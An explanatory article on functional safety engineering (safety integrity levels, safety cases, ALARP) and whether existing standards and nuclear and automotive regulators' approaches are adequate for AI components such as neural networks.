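# Whether existing safety, security and software engineering standards are enough for AI components

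## How engineering standards keep software-controlled systems safe

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes sure control and protection functions work when needed, or fail safely when they cannot. It covers the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, railway signalling, the anti-lock brakes of a car and the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Engineers in these fields work to written standards, the most general of which is IEC 61508. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. The software part of a third edition reached the final-draft stage in June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry from DPS, the Albanian standards body. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to process plants, IEC 61513 to nuclear instruments and ISO 26262 to cars. Civil aviation has its own software document,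 DO-178C.

These standards developed around electronics designed by people and software written line by line. Companies now want to use AI components, such as neural networks, in the same systems. These components get their behaviour from data rather than from a programmer, and engineers disagree about how much of the old method still works for them. Some regard the existing standards as a sound starting point, others want separate standards for learned components, and others would rely on simpler parts around the AI for safety and require little of the AI itself. Judging between these views requires understanding the conventional method, which the example of a small plant illustrates.

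### A reactor that must not overheat

In a chemical reactor whose reaction gives off heat, cooling water carries the heat away and an ordinary control system holds the vessel near 150 °C (the figures here are illustrative). Above 180 °C the reaction speeds itself up, the pressure climbs and the vessel can burst. The plant therefore has a trip, consisting of a temperature sensor, a small computer that compares the reading with a limit of 170 °C, and a valve that shuts off the feed when the reading exceeds it. Nuclear reactors have trips that work on the same principle. In an overview of its standard, IEC (2022) calls these parts the sensor, the logic solver and the final element, and treats the whole loop as one safety function, so the function fails if the valve sticks, even if the computer works perfectly.

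Before designing a trip, engineers work out what could go wrong. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. To find hazards, engineers often hold a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant piece by piece with a list of guidewords. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), lists guidewords such as "none", "too much", "too late" and "opposite". Applying "none" to the flow of cooling water leads the team to the runaway reaction. Applying "too late" to the feed valve leads them to a trip that operates as designed but too late to protect anyone. A fault tree works backwards from the burst vessel to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

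Each remedy can introduce new hazards, so the team must repeat the hazard analysis. If it adds a fire suppression system, for example, it must consider what happens when that system fails. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide the conventional process into eight steps, from describing the environment to making the final argument for safety. They count hazard analysis among the steps most prone to failure, and it depends far more on human skill and experience than on any notation or tool.

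The next step is to set a figure for acceptable risk. The IEC defines tolerable risk by the current values of society, so the figure does not come from a calculation. For airliners, regulators ask that catastrophic failures be so unlikely that none is expected over the service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, translate this into a rate of about one failure in a billion flying hours.

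Suppose the team estimates that, without protection, the vessel would burst and kill someone about once in 10 years, and that the company and its regulator will tolerate once in 20,000 years. Protection must then cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. Engineers split this factor among the available safety functions. They might count on a mechanical relief valve for a factor of 10, which leaves 200 for the trip. An operator watching an alarm could provide some of the reduction, but not much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes in its guidance on plant control systems that an operator fails to act correctly about one time in 10, and one time in 100 at best.

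The trip now has two specifications. It must shut the feed valve within, say, two seconds of the temperature reaching 170 °C, and it may fail to do so on no more than one demand in 200. The second specification is its required reliability, called safety integrity. IEC 61508 sorts safety integrity targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | Risk reduction factor | Occasional demand: average probability of failure per demand | Frequent demand or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
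| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The per-demand column applies to functions that are needed no more than once a year. The per-hour column applies to functions in frequent or constant use, such as a car's steering control. The two columns agree because a year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a trip that faces one demand a year and fails one time in 10 fails dangerously about once in 100,000 hours. The reactor's trip has a target of one failure in 200 demands, or 0.005, which puts it in SIL 2. The bands are easy to misread. A slide in IEC's own overview places a function that cuts risk by a factor of 80 in SIL 2, although by the table it belongs in SIL 1.

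### Failures by chance and failures by mistake

A trip can fail to meet its target in two ways. One is random failure, such as a relay wearing out or a sensor burning through. Nobody can predict when a given relay will fail, but the maker knows from thousands of others how often they fail, so engineers can assign a failure rate.

Some dangerous faults stay hidden until a technician tests the trip, so the chance that it has already failed grows between tests. If these faults occur at a rate of λ per hour and the tests are T hours apart, the chance rises from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, and averages about λT/2. With one hidden dangerous fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), the average is 0.0044, which meets the target of 0.005. If the company tests the same equipment every two years instead, the average doubles and the trip no longer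 meets its target.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the specification put the sensor in a part of the vessel that stays cool while the middle overheats, or a programmer made the computer ignore any reading that jumps too fast, assuming it must be noise. Because nothing wears out, the trip will pass its yearly test for decades, but it will fail every time those conditions arise. This is systematic failure, which comes from a mistake in specification, design or code. All software failure is systematic. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), guidance for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the failure depends on input and stored values that happen to send the program down a path with a fault in it. A second identical computer is little help, because it may read the same values and take the same path.

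In the 1970s designers worried mostly about random hardware failure. Systematic failure became the larger concern as systems grew more complex, and IEC gives this as the reason SILs exist. Its overview cites an HSE study of 34 incidents in which control systems failed in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, design and implementation in 15%, operation and maintenance in 15%, and installation in 6%. The sample is small and does not separate software failures from others. Still, about two thirds of the failures were in the system before it entered service, and spare hardware would not have removed them.

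Engineers can estimate the failure rate of software by running it many times and counting the failures. A system that fails with probability *p* on each demand survives *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that *p* is no worse than 1 in 10,000, engineers need enough tests to bring that expression below 0.01, or about 46,000 tests without a failure. This is laborious but possible for a reactor protection system, and ONR recommends it as supporting evidence. The tests must resemble the real demands in kind and proportion, each must start with the system in the same state, and engineers must be able to determine the correct result for every test. If one test fails, the developers correct the fault and must test the revised program again.

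For the airliner's billion hours the method is hopeless. Bloomfield and Rushby put the necessary test time at around 115,000 years.

### Rules for the work in place of a measured rate

The standards therefore govern how people make the software. The nuclear regulators' common position, which ONR publishes, treats it as widely accepted that an assessment must cover the methods used to develop the code as well as tests of the finished code. Higher safety integrity levels (SILs) require stricter methods. A design must meet three separate requirements to reach SIL 2: its hardware's calculated likelihood of dangerous failure must be low enough, the hardware must have at least the redundancy and self-checks required for that level, and the development process must be rigorous enough.

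ONR's guidance illustrates the rigour expected for a reactor protection system of the highest class. Developers must be able to trace each test back to the specification. People from a separate department, ideally under different managers, check the work. Tests run every line of code at least once and cover every branch, where the program can go one way or another. The program runs in a fixed sequence. Coding rules discourage recursion, allocating memory while the program runs, and nesting conditions more than four deep, all of which make a program harder for someone else to analyse. Analysts translate the final machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification, to check whether compilation introduced anything unintended. After installation, the complete system may run on site for 12 months before the reactor starts up.

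ONR divides this evidence into two legs. "Production excellence" is the developer's own demonstration of good work, and "independent confidence building" is a fresh examination of the finished product by people outside the supplier. Both have to be sound. If the outside examiners find a significant number of faults, the developer must review its whole process as well as correct them, because they are evidence that the process let other faults through.

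Checking has two parts, verification and validation. Verification establishes that each stage of the work satisfies the one before it, so that the design meets the requirements and the code meets the design. Validation tests whether the complete system does what it was supposed to do. Bloomfield and Rushby add a third check, which they call innocuity. It establishes that any code that does not derive from a requirement, such as the unused part of a software library, has no unacceptable effect.

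None of this produces a failure rate. When a supplier calls software SIL 2, it means the developers followed the methods for SIL 2. Concluding from this that the software fails less than once in 100 demands takes expert judgement. ONR has its inspectors assess software faults qualitatively, based on complexity, process, testing and operating experience. For any single computer-based safety system, it accepts no claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands, and it expects SIL 4 methods even for that. The table allows claims as low as 1 in 100,000 for a SIL 4 function.

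The best evidence on whether this judgement is sound comes from aviation. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The software-related accidents came from requirements that were wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight control software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, a hazard the developers had not dealt with. The prescribed process therefore has a very good record of making programs match their specifications, but a weaker record of ensuring that the specifications suit real-world conditions, which is consistent with HSE's 44% figure.

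### Layers, and what can defeat them all at once

Safety engineers would use several protective layers rather than rely on the trip alone, arranging them so that no single failure leads to harm. This is called defence in depth. The layers here are the normal temperature control, the alarm and its operator, the trip, the relief valve and perhaps a blast wall, which would limit deaths if the reactor burst.

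Within a layer, engineers can use redundancy, which means having several of the same component. For example, a system might have three temperature sensors and trip when any two pass the limit. This works well against random failure. Diversity means using different methods for the same job, such as a pressure switch beside the thermometers, or a second program written by another team with other tools. Separation keeps the layers apart, with their own cables and power supplies and no shared network. Designers also use separation inside the software, splitting the safety functions from everything else so that the part that needs the most scrutiny stays small.

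Diversity and separation guard against common-cause failure, in which several layers fail at once for the same reason. A power cut is the obvious example. HSE's guidance also names wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel, which are easier to miss. For instance, a single technician using the wrong calibration sheet can disable all three thermometers.

The team multiplied a factor of 10 for the relief valve by 200 for the trip to get 2,000, which is right only if the two fail independently. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in 10 million. The designers typically claimed 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary and multiplied the two. Their case relied on the secondary being simple hardware with no complex computer. ONR still considers it an open question, despite significant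 research, whether the figures for two complex computer systems can be multiplied. It therefore normally expects a simple hardware backup wherever a function needs to do better than 1 in 10,000 and failure could release large amounts of radioactive material.

### The safety case

The person who decides whether a plant may run does so on the basis of a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument is structured as a tree. At the top is a claim, for instance that the vessel will burst no more than once in 20,000 years. Below it are the claims it depends on: that the HAZOP found every credible way the vessel could overheat, that the trip shuts the valve in time, and that the trip and the relief valve share no cause of failure. At the bottom are test records, calculations and inspection reports. It is easy to write such an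 argument for a conclusion you have already reached, and Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers. They want the people who write a safety case to include their doubts in it, and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

Even after the company meets its target, British law requires it to reduce risk further "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The company weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of a further precaution, and may decline the precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. If another thermometer would halve the remaining risk for the price of a day's production, the company fits it, even though the trip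 already meets SIL 2. For software, ONR expects the operator to explain why additional measures would not be reasonably practicable.

### What security standards add

Everything so far assumes that nobody is trying to burst the vessel. A systematic fault may lie in a program for years because the conditions that trigger it never arise, but an attacker can search for the fault and create those conditions. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 sets binding requirements about malicious action only for the hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to security standards such as IEC 62443. Those standards start from a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, by what route and with what means. They call for least privilege, which gives each person and program only the access the job needs, and for patching, which is the prompt repair of newly found weaknesses. Patching can conflict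 with safety practice, because security staff want to change software quickly, whereas ONR expects each change to a safety system to be analysed and then tested on identical equipment away from the plant. ONR also prefers to keep the trip off other networks, which makes this conflict less frequent.

### When one part is trained

Suppose the owner now replaces the 170 °C threshold check with a neural network, trained on years of sensor readings to recognise a runaway reaction before the temperature gets that high. The earlier warning could be valuable. The HAZOP, the tolerable frequency and the target of one failure in 200 stay the same, since none of them depends on what is inside the logic solver. (Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even those steps become hard with a general-purpose model sold for many different uses, because nobody knows its operating environment in advance.) The relay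 and the valve still wear out at known rates.

Specification and verification are the first steps to become difficult when a component is trained rather than programmed. A reviewer can point to the line of code that contains the number 170, but no line in the network corresponds to "recognise a runaway". Test coverage also loses most of its meaning, because a typical network performs the same arithmetic on every input, so a single test may run every line. IET describes a gap between the way people build AI and the methods that safety standards recommend, and expects engineers to fill it with other arguments for safety. ALARP is also hard to apply if nobody can estimate the risk. The open questions are which conventional steps still work for a trained component, and what can replace those that do not.

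## The view that existing standards are a sound starting point

Nuclear regulators hold this view. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a statement of shared principles that creates no new requirements. The regulators acknowledge that the nuclear standards were not written with AI in mind, but they expect the main principles behind those standards, including simplicity, redundancy, diversity and the separation of layers, to apply to AI.

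The regulators base their argument on a nuclear operator's legal duty to show that it has adequately controlled the risks of its plant. This duty is the same whether the plant uses a relay, a program or a neural network. ONR (2024), in its policy on AI, describes the British regime as "technology neutral" and applies the same principles to AI as to other technology. Operators already know how to arrange defence in depth and provide an independent backup, and ONR expects them to do both when they use AI in a safety function. The regulators also think the industry is unlikely to agree on nuclear standards for AI in the near future, which leaves companies that want to use AI with little alternative to existing standards until then.

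### Choosing the nearest standards and finding the gaps

Suppose a company wants to put an AI system in the control room of a nuclear power station to help operators make decisions. No standard covers this. The three regulators would expect the company to collect the closest standards, and they list candidates: IEC 61839 on dividing control-room work between people and machines, IEC 61772 on display screens, IEC 61226 on ranking functions by their importance to safety, IEC 60880 on software for the most important of those functions, and IEC 62645 on cyber security. The company then carries out a gap analysis, marking each requirement it cannot apply because of something peculiar to the AI. For each gap, it has to find another way to control the risk. This might be an AI technique that gives some confidence about how the system could fail, or a conventional device to which the existing standards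 apply in full.

The regulators' discussion of control-room staff suggests one possible gap, though they do not work the example through. Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits behind their panels and compare instruments, so they usually notice when an indication is wrong. They cannot check a neural network's advice this way, because nobody can readily trace how its output follows from its inputs. Some operators may second-guess everything it recommends, while others may come to trust it completely and stop checking, so that they no longer serve as a backup. The company could fill this gap with extra training, a display of how uncertain each piece of advice is, or an ordinary program that limits what the AI can recommend.

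The company should first ask whether it needs AI at all. Engineers prefer the simplest technology that will do the job, because they can analyse its failures and foresee most of them. By this test, a simpler alternative will sometimes be better than AI. Where AI does offer an added benefit, the regulators suggest pairing it with the simplest possible technology to stop an unforeseen failure from causing harm. They also accept that some failures are tolerable. Their example is a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through gloves fitted into the wall. An AI system that took over the work might damage the cabinet, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers would avoid.

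A gap analysis done for NRC and published in October 2024 covered the agency's entire body of regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. NRC summarises the result by calling its framework "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas that need clarification. In *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, Dennis (2025), an NRC data scientist and a principal author of the three regulators' paper, counts 71 guides with potential gaps, or about one in seven. Some guides implicitly assume that a person will carry out an action. Others describe the tests before a plant starts up and may leave out the AI. For a plant that runs itself, reviewers would also have to reinterpret the guides on keeping spaces habitable. Dennis reports that the AI standards written by professional societies do not readily fill these gaps, so adopting them wholesale would not be enough.

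### Sorting uses by consequence and autonomy

How much work a gap analysis takes depends on what the AI does. CNSC, ONR and NRC sort AI uses into four regions by how significant a failure would be and how autonomous the AI is.

| Region | Effect of a failure on safety or security | Who decides | What the regulators expect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Minimal or none | A person, with help from the AI | More flexibility in how the company deploys it |
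| 2 | Minimal or none | The AI, with little or no human intervention | Upkeep of the model and control of changes, since people have less time to step in |
| 3 | Potentially significant | A person, with help from the AI | Robust checking of every output before anyone acts on it |
| 4 | Potentially significant | The AI, with little or no human intervention | An AI that works properly, or sturdier parts that contain its failures |

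A tool that helps engineers design or maintain a safety system belongs in region 3. An engineer has time to check its output, but an error the engineer misses could stay hidden in the safety system for years. If several power stations use the same tool, their safety systems may all contain the same error, which is an industry-wide common-cause failure. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms fall in region 4. A person might be able to check their output in principle, but not in the time available.

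It can be hard to tell which region a use belongs in. The regulators describe an AI system that analyses maintenance data from a power station's turbine and recommends which jobs to drop. Its mistakes could affect safety, even though they appear to risk only money. With less maintenance, the turbine may have more unnecessary trips, and a turbine trip can lead to a reactor trip, which places a demand on the reactor's protection system. Suppose the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000 (the figures here are illustrative). If turbine trips cause one demand a year, the protection system will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. If they cause three demands a year, it will fail about once in 3,300 years, even though the protection system itself has not changed.

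Engineers would find this chain through ordinary hazard analysis if they thought to include a maintenance tool. The regulators offer three questions for deciding how seriously to take such a tool: can it introduce a fault, can it miss an existing one, and can anyone verify its output by other means? The four regions only rank uses, and the regulators do not say how to quantify the risk in any of them.

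They concede that present standards for designing and justifying AI in nuclear plants do not give enough assurance in regions 3 and 4, where the consequences of failure are high. They add that no method exists for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, and they think a company would find it "very challenging" to justify AI at all for some uses. A company that starts from the existing standards may therefore conclude that it should not proceed.

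### What ONR found when it tried real proposals

ONR has tested the approach on proposals from industry in what it calls regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a possible use together before anyone applies for permission. The first, in 2023, covered AI for planning plant maintenance and for guiding robots in constrained spaces, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. The second ran for seven months to March 2026, and ONR reports on it in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026). The industrial partners were Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. HSE, the Environment Agency and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator also took part. The participants drafted mock safety arguments around three claims: that the requirements were well enough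 defined, that the system met them at first, and that it would keep meeting them.

Both uses involved models that learn from labelled images and then stay fixed. In the first, an AI system would read radiographs of welds, where a missed defect could let radioactive material leak. One model would separate films without defects from those with defects, and another would judge which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film judged to have an actionable defect but check the cleared films only periodically. The target was the industry's current standard of detecting 90% of actionable defects, demonstrated with 95% confidence.

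This target shows how an existing standard can fit a learned component unchanged, because it specifies how well the inspection must work and leaves the method open. It is also easy to test in principle. A model that finds only 90% of defects would find 29 out of 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so 29 successes without a miss would be enough. Suitable defects are hard to find, however, because manufacturers make good welds, and ONR suggests that developers may need synthetic images or data from other applications. The 29 successes mean little unless those images resemble the defects that will occur in use. The developers had also left images of normal welds out of the training and test data, and a test on such data can measure how often the model misses a defect but not how often it would flag a sound weld and cause needless work.

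The second use was in nuclear waste. At one stage, a camera would film drops of sludge, a model would trace how they deform, and an algorithm would estimate how runny the sludge is. An operator would use the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to get two out of every three drops right. That would be far too low for a system that shuts down a reactor, but it may be adequate for advice that a qualified person weighs before acting.

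A related proposal was to have AI pick particular items out of mixed waste. People now do this by hand and have sent no items to the wrong category. The companies want to work faster while keeping errors at zero. The model detects about 80% of the items it should. A separate gamma detector, without AI, would check the radioactivity of the items the model identifies. From this description, the detector should catch a wrongly chosen item more easily than one the model overlooked, so what happens to the rest of the waste matters a lot.

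ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would conflict with the existing framework. It cautioned that its information was limited, that the finding is not a formal regulatory position, and that whether either use is acceptable will depend on its detailed design. The test was also fairly gentle, because the project's stated aim was to speed up the deployment of AI, and in some of the proposals other steps in the work already covered part of the consequences if the AI failed.

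ONR's technical findings are more useful than its headline. It reports that narrow models, which do one job, are easier to validate than generative AI meant for many purposes, since a person can look at a radiograph and see whether the model was right. Companies have to decide in advance how to trade missed defects against false alarms. They also need a way to judge how much of the safety argument to redo after a change, including an unintended change in the incoming data. ONR identifies a more basic problem, which is that engineers cannot always define in advance how an AI component should behave. When the requirements are incomplete, the risk assessment has no clear reference point. This affects the first of the three claims in the mock arguments, and the other two depend on that claim.

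In the same report, ONR summarises research that it commissioned, with support from the consultancy Adelard, and published in April 2026. The research found that, as the regulators had conceded in 2024, researchers have not yet found a suitable way to assure the safety and security of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. But it also found that companies could successfully deploy AI combined with other technology in a wide range of nuclear applications.

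### Plant monitoring, in theory and in a mock review

Participants in an international exercise reached similar conclusions about a more demanding use. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency describes the exercise in *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Regulators and technical bodies from seven countries, including France, Japan and South Korea, supported the project. The participants wrote a mock safety case for a hypothetical AI system that monitors live data from a power station for anomalies.

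The participants wanted the system to give reasons for each alarm that people could audit. They concluded that such explanations were not enough on their own for uses with high safety implications, although some had hoped they would solve the problem of trust. They also asked for good, representative data and defence in depth. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that when they discussed using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits, they insisted even more on diverse and redundant barriers, and suggested having rule-based software or a physics model corroborate the AI's output. Better monitoring can improve safety margins, but if the operator uses it as a reason to reduce other margins, the plant's safety comes to depend on the monitoring.

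*What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a trial review in the United States of AI software for a real piece of equipment, which purifies the liquid sodium used as a coolant in some reactors. Argonne National Laboratory prepared a mock submission, and Sandia National Laboratories developed a way to evaluate it. The software compares sensor readings with a physical model, calibrated on past data, and ranks the likely faults by probability. It is easier to understand than most neural networks.

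Even so, the reviewers had many questions. They asked how the developers had divided the data between training and testing, how they had set the threshold for raising an alarm, what would happen if someone removed a faulty sensor, and what performance would be good enough for deployment. The last question matters most, because without a required level of performance a reviewer can judge whether the developers were careful but not whether the component is safe enough. For the reactor trip, engineers derived that level, one failure in 200 demands, from the tolerable frequency of harm. Vilim and colleagues agree that the required accuracy of an AI component should come from its effect on the safety of the system, but they list this as future work.

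### Applying established thresholds in full

In a stricter form of the view, that figure is non-negotiable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that society has already decided how much risk it will accept from safety-critical and defence systems, and that AI should meet the same thresholds. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies. They write mainly about military use of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, but extend the argument to civilian infrastructure.

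Khlaaf and West base their view on the work of Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis. In his account, engineers estimate how large a risk is, while elected representatives and regulators decide how much of it the public should bear. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people exposed, comparable to the ordinary risks of daily life. Khlaaf and West point out that the United States developed such limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union, and therefore reject the idea that competition with China justifies looser ones today.

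Khlaaf and West object that AI companies have begun to set safety targets as well as show that their systems meet them. In conventional practice, someone else sets the target, and a safety case shows that the system meets it. They criticise Google DeepMind, whose framework for its most advanced models uses the safety case to help set the target. They also object to promises that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined the term or attached a number to it. They argue that general tests of ability do not help, because safety depends on what a system is used for. Aviation authorities, for example, certify a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements and have no test for vehicles in general.

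Khlaaf and West write that long-established engineering principles "would deem many AI systems unsafe and insecure for military use". They don't explicitly call for a ban on AI that misses the thresholds, but it follows from their position that nobody should use a system if its developers cannot show that it meets the threshold required for approval.

Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as the threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Participants in NEA's exercise disagreed, and thought that the industry's long experience of human decision-making could provide a basis for what to expect of AI. The weld radiographs support Khlaaf and West's objection, because they show how equal detection rates can carry different risks. Suppose a radiographer and a model each find 90% of defects. If the radiographer misses one here and there through tiredness,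 the misses are scattered across the plant. If the model cannot detect one kind of flaw, it may miss every weld from a single faulty machine, and those welds could all be in the same pipe.

Comparing AI with people is still useful. When a company chooses between sorting radioactive waste by hand and with AI, the workers' radiation dose is part of the risk, and ALARP requires the company to consider it. Khlaaf and West themselves accept ALARP. The company can apply both tests by first discarding any option above the threshold and then comparing those that remain.

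The stricter view is less restrictive than it sounds, because its thresholds apply to whole functions and systems. A waste-sorting model that finds 80% of items could be part of a system that meets a demanding target if other equipment reliably catches what the model misses. The thresholds do rule out crediting the AI with a share of the risk reduction that nobody can substantiate. The three regulators reached a similar conclusion about region 4.

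The stricter view is harder to use where no threshold exists. Safety integrity levels apply to defined functions such as the reactor trip, and there is no comparable figure for advising a control-room operator or translating an intercepted message. Khlaaf and West concede that governments have not agreed on tolerable risks for AI and that setting such limits can take years or decades. Until then, their rule gives a definite answer when AI takes over a job that already has a target, but much less guidance on new jobs.

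### Who closes the gaps, and when

British nuclear law mostly sets goals and leaves the method to the operator, whereas a prescriptive regime specifies what the operator must do. ONR considers the British approach better suited to AI. This view has some merit, because a prescriptive regulator would have to rewrite its rules on test coverage, which mean little for a neural network, while a duty to show that the trip is reliable enough could stay as it is.

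The same flexibility makes ONR's main finding less informative. A framework that requires only adequate control of risk could hardly conflict with any technology, so the absence of a conflict is little evidence that anyone can satisfy it. British inspectors usually judge whether an operator has done enough by comparing its work with recognised good practice. ONR says good practice for AI is still emerging, and that extensive use and regulatory scrutiny have yet to validate it. Operators can therefore choose their own method, but they lack the examples they would normally use to judge whether they have chosen well. In the meantime, ONR expects each application to have its own framework of evidence.

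The operator is legally responsible for closing the gaps. ONR found that the nuclear sector has limited skills for assessing AI products, and that suppliers' concerns about intellectual property may make it harder for operators to obtain evidence. An operator may therefore be responsible for a component that it cannot fully examine and that its own staff cannot assess.

Regulators could take over some of the work by writing guidance, but they have made slow progress. In April 2024 ONR promised new guidance on AI for its inspectors within twelve months. The documents that informed its latest sandbox were research reports, statements of principle and IET's guide, none of which is a binding standard. NEA's participants recommended setting up working groups to write guidance on verifying AI and on the practical limits of its use. Dennis reports that an NRC working group ranked new regulations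 among the least desirable options, along with changing nothing and relying on AI standards from professional bodies. It preferred guidance written topic by topic, and in September 2025 it was still asking companies whether they wanted the agency or the industry to lead. Dennis notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

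On timing, ONR proposes that companies proceed gradually, beginning with uses where failure matters little, applying strict controls, and relaxing those that experience shows to be unnecessary. This is a sensible way to learn about a waste-sorting machine, whose mistakes people can count, but it is less certain to lead to region 4. ONR warns that lessons from one application may not transfer well to another that relies more heavily on the AI's decisions. A protection system also faces so few real demands that its operators would wait a very long time to learn from its mistakes.

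## The view that learned components need standards of their own

The nuclear regulators expect each company to find its own substitute for every requirement it cannot apply to AI. Other engineers would rather write the substitutes once, in standards for learned components. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) argue that when engineers build systems from data instead of explicit rules, the methods for checking those systems must also rely more on data. Standards committees have begun this work. In January 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC published the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted unchanged. That December, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles.

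The case for separate standards depends on how much of conventional assurance fails for trained components. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for ONR, attributes these failures to assumptions that conventional methods mostly leave unstated.

### What conventional methods take for granted

Conventional assurance tries to show that a system always responds correctly or fails safely, which assumes that someone has specified the correct response to every input. For the reactor trip, one sentence about 170 °C is enough. For a car that must brake for pedestrians, developers can write "detect every pedestrian", but TR 5469 points out that it is hard to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. In practice, developers collect pictures and label the pedestrians in them, and this training data becomes the real specification. If few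 pictures show people in wheelchairs, the data unintentionally specify something narrower than the written requirement.

Better drafting would not solve this because, as Adelard observes, a team that could state the right output for every input could probably write an ordinary program to produce it. The difficulty varies with the task, though. Some standards for protective sensors reduce the detection of a person to measurable conditions, such as the number of pixels that must return a value within a given tolerance, and engineers can also apply those conditions to a learned component.

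Suppose the developers notice the gap and add 5,000 pictures of wheelchair users. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could trace the new requirement to the module that implements it, and then to a test of that module. A trained network has no such module, because training spreads the influence of the new pictures across its numerical weights. The reviewer can confirm that the developers used the pictures, but cannot identify which part of the design meets the requirement.

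Conventional methods also assume that engineers can find faults and remove them. If a programmer types "less than" instead of "greater than", a review or a test can reveal the mistake, and the programmer corrects one line. But when a network misses a wheelchair user at dusk, the code may be correct, the labels accurate and the training free of problems. Adelard considers the notion of a fault contestable here and prefers "error", meaning any behaviour that does not meet the design intent. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road. They see the demand to resolve every known error as the main obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to automated driving. Their example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 m and judge the distance to within 1 m. No current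 perception system meets this every time, so intensive testing will always find another violation.

Retraining is the usual way to correct an error, and it can change the network's behaviour on every input. In a conventional program, a correction to the braking module should not affect the wipers, so developers test the change and repeat a selection of the old tests. After training on the wheelchair pictures, the network may start to miss cyclists it used to detect, so the developers have to repeat all the tests. Engineers also can no longer assess safety measures separately, because data added to reduce one risk may weaken the protection against another. Ullrich and colleagues extend the point to models bought from a supplier. Validating a general image model once is not enough if the company then adapts it to several tasks, because the adaptation changes the weights and the earlier validation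 no longer counts.

Finally, testers cannot try every input, so they infer from each test how the component will handle similar inputs. If the reactor trip operates at 171 °C and at 200 °C, it should also operate at 185 °C, because one comparison covers the whole range. A learned component can be much less regular, giving wrong answers for inputs that lie between ones it handles correctly. A network that detects a wheelchair user at 20 m and at 30 m might miss the same person at 25 m. There are far too many possible camera images for testers to rule out such errors by adding tests.

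Ordinary software never satisfied these assumptions perfectly. Specifications have gaps, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed, and a small correction sometimes breaks something elsewhere. But engineers can usually investigate a problem in a conventional program and narrow it down, whereas for most learned components they have only the data and the test results to work from.

### Systematic failures that engineers treat as random

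In principle, an AI component fails systematically. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, it will miss the same pedestrian when it receives that image again. Engineers would normally find the triggering condition and remove it. Adelard considers a systematic analysis of the inputs that cause failure "essentially impossible" for AI, and therefore finds it more practical to treat the failures as random. The randomness comes from the unpredictable mixture of clothing, light and posture on the street, which occasionally includes a combination that the network gets wrong.

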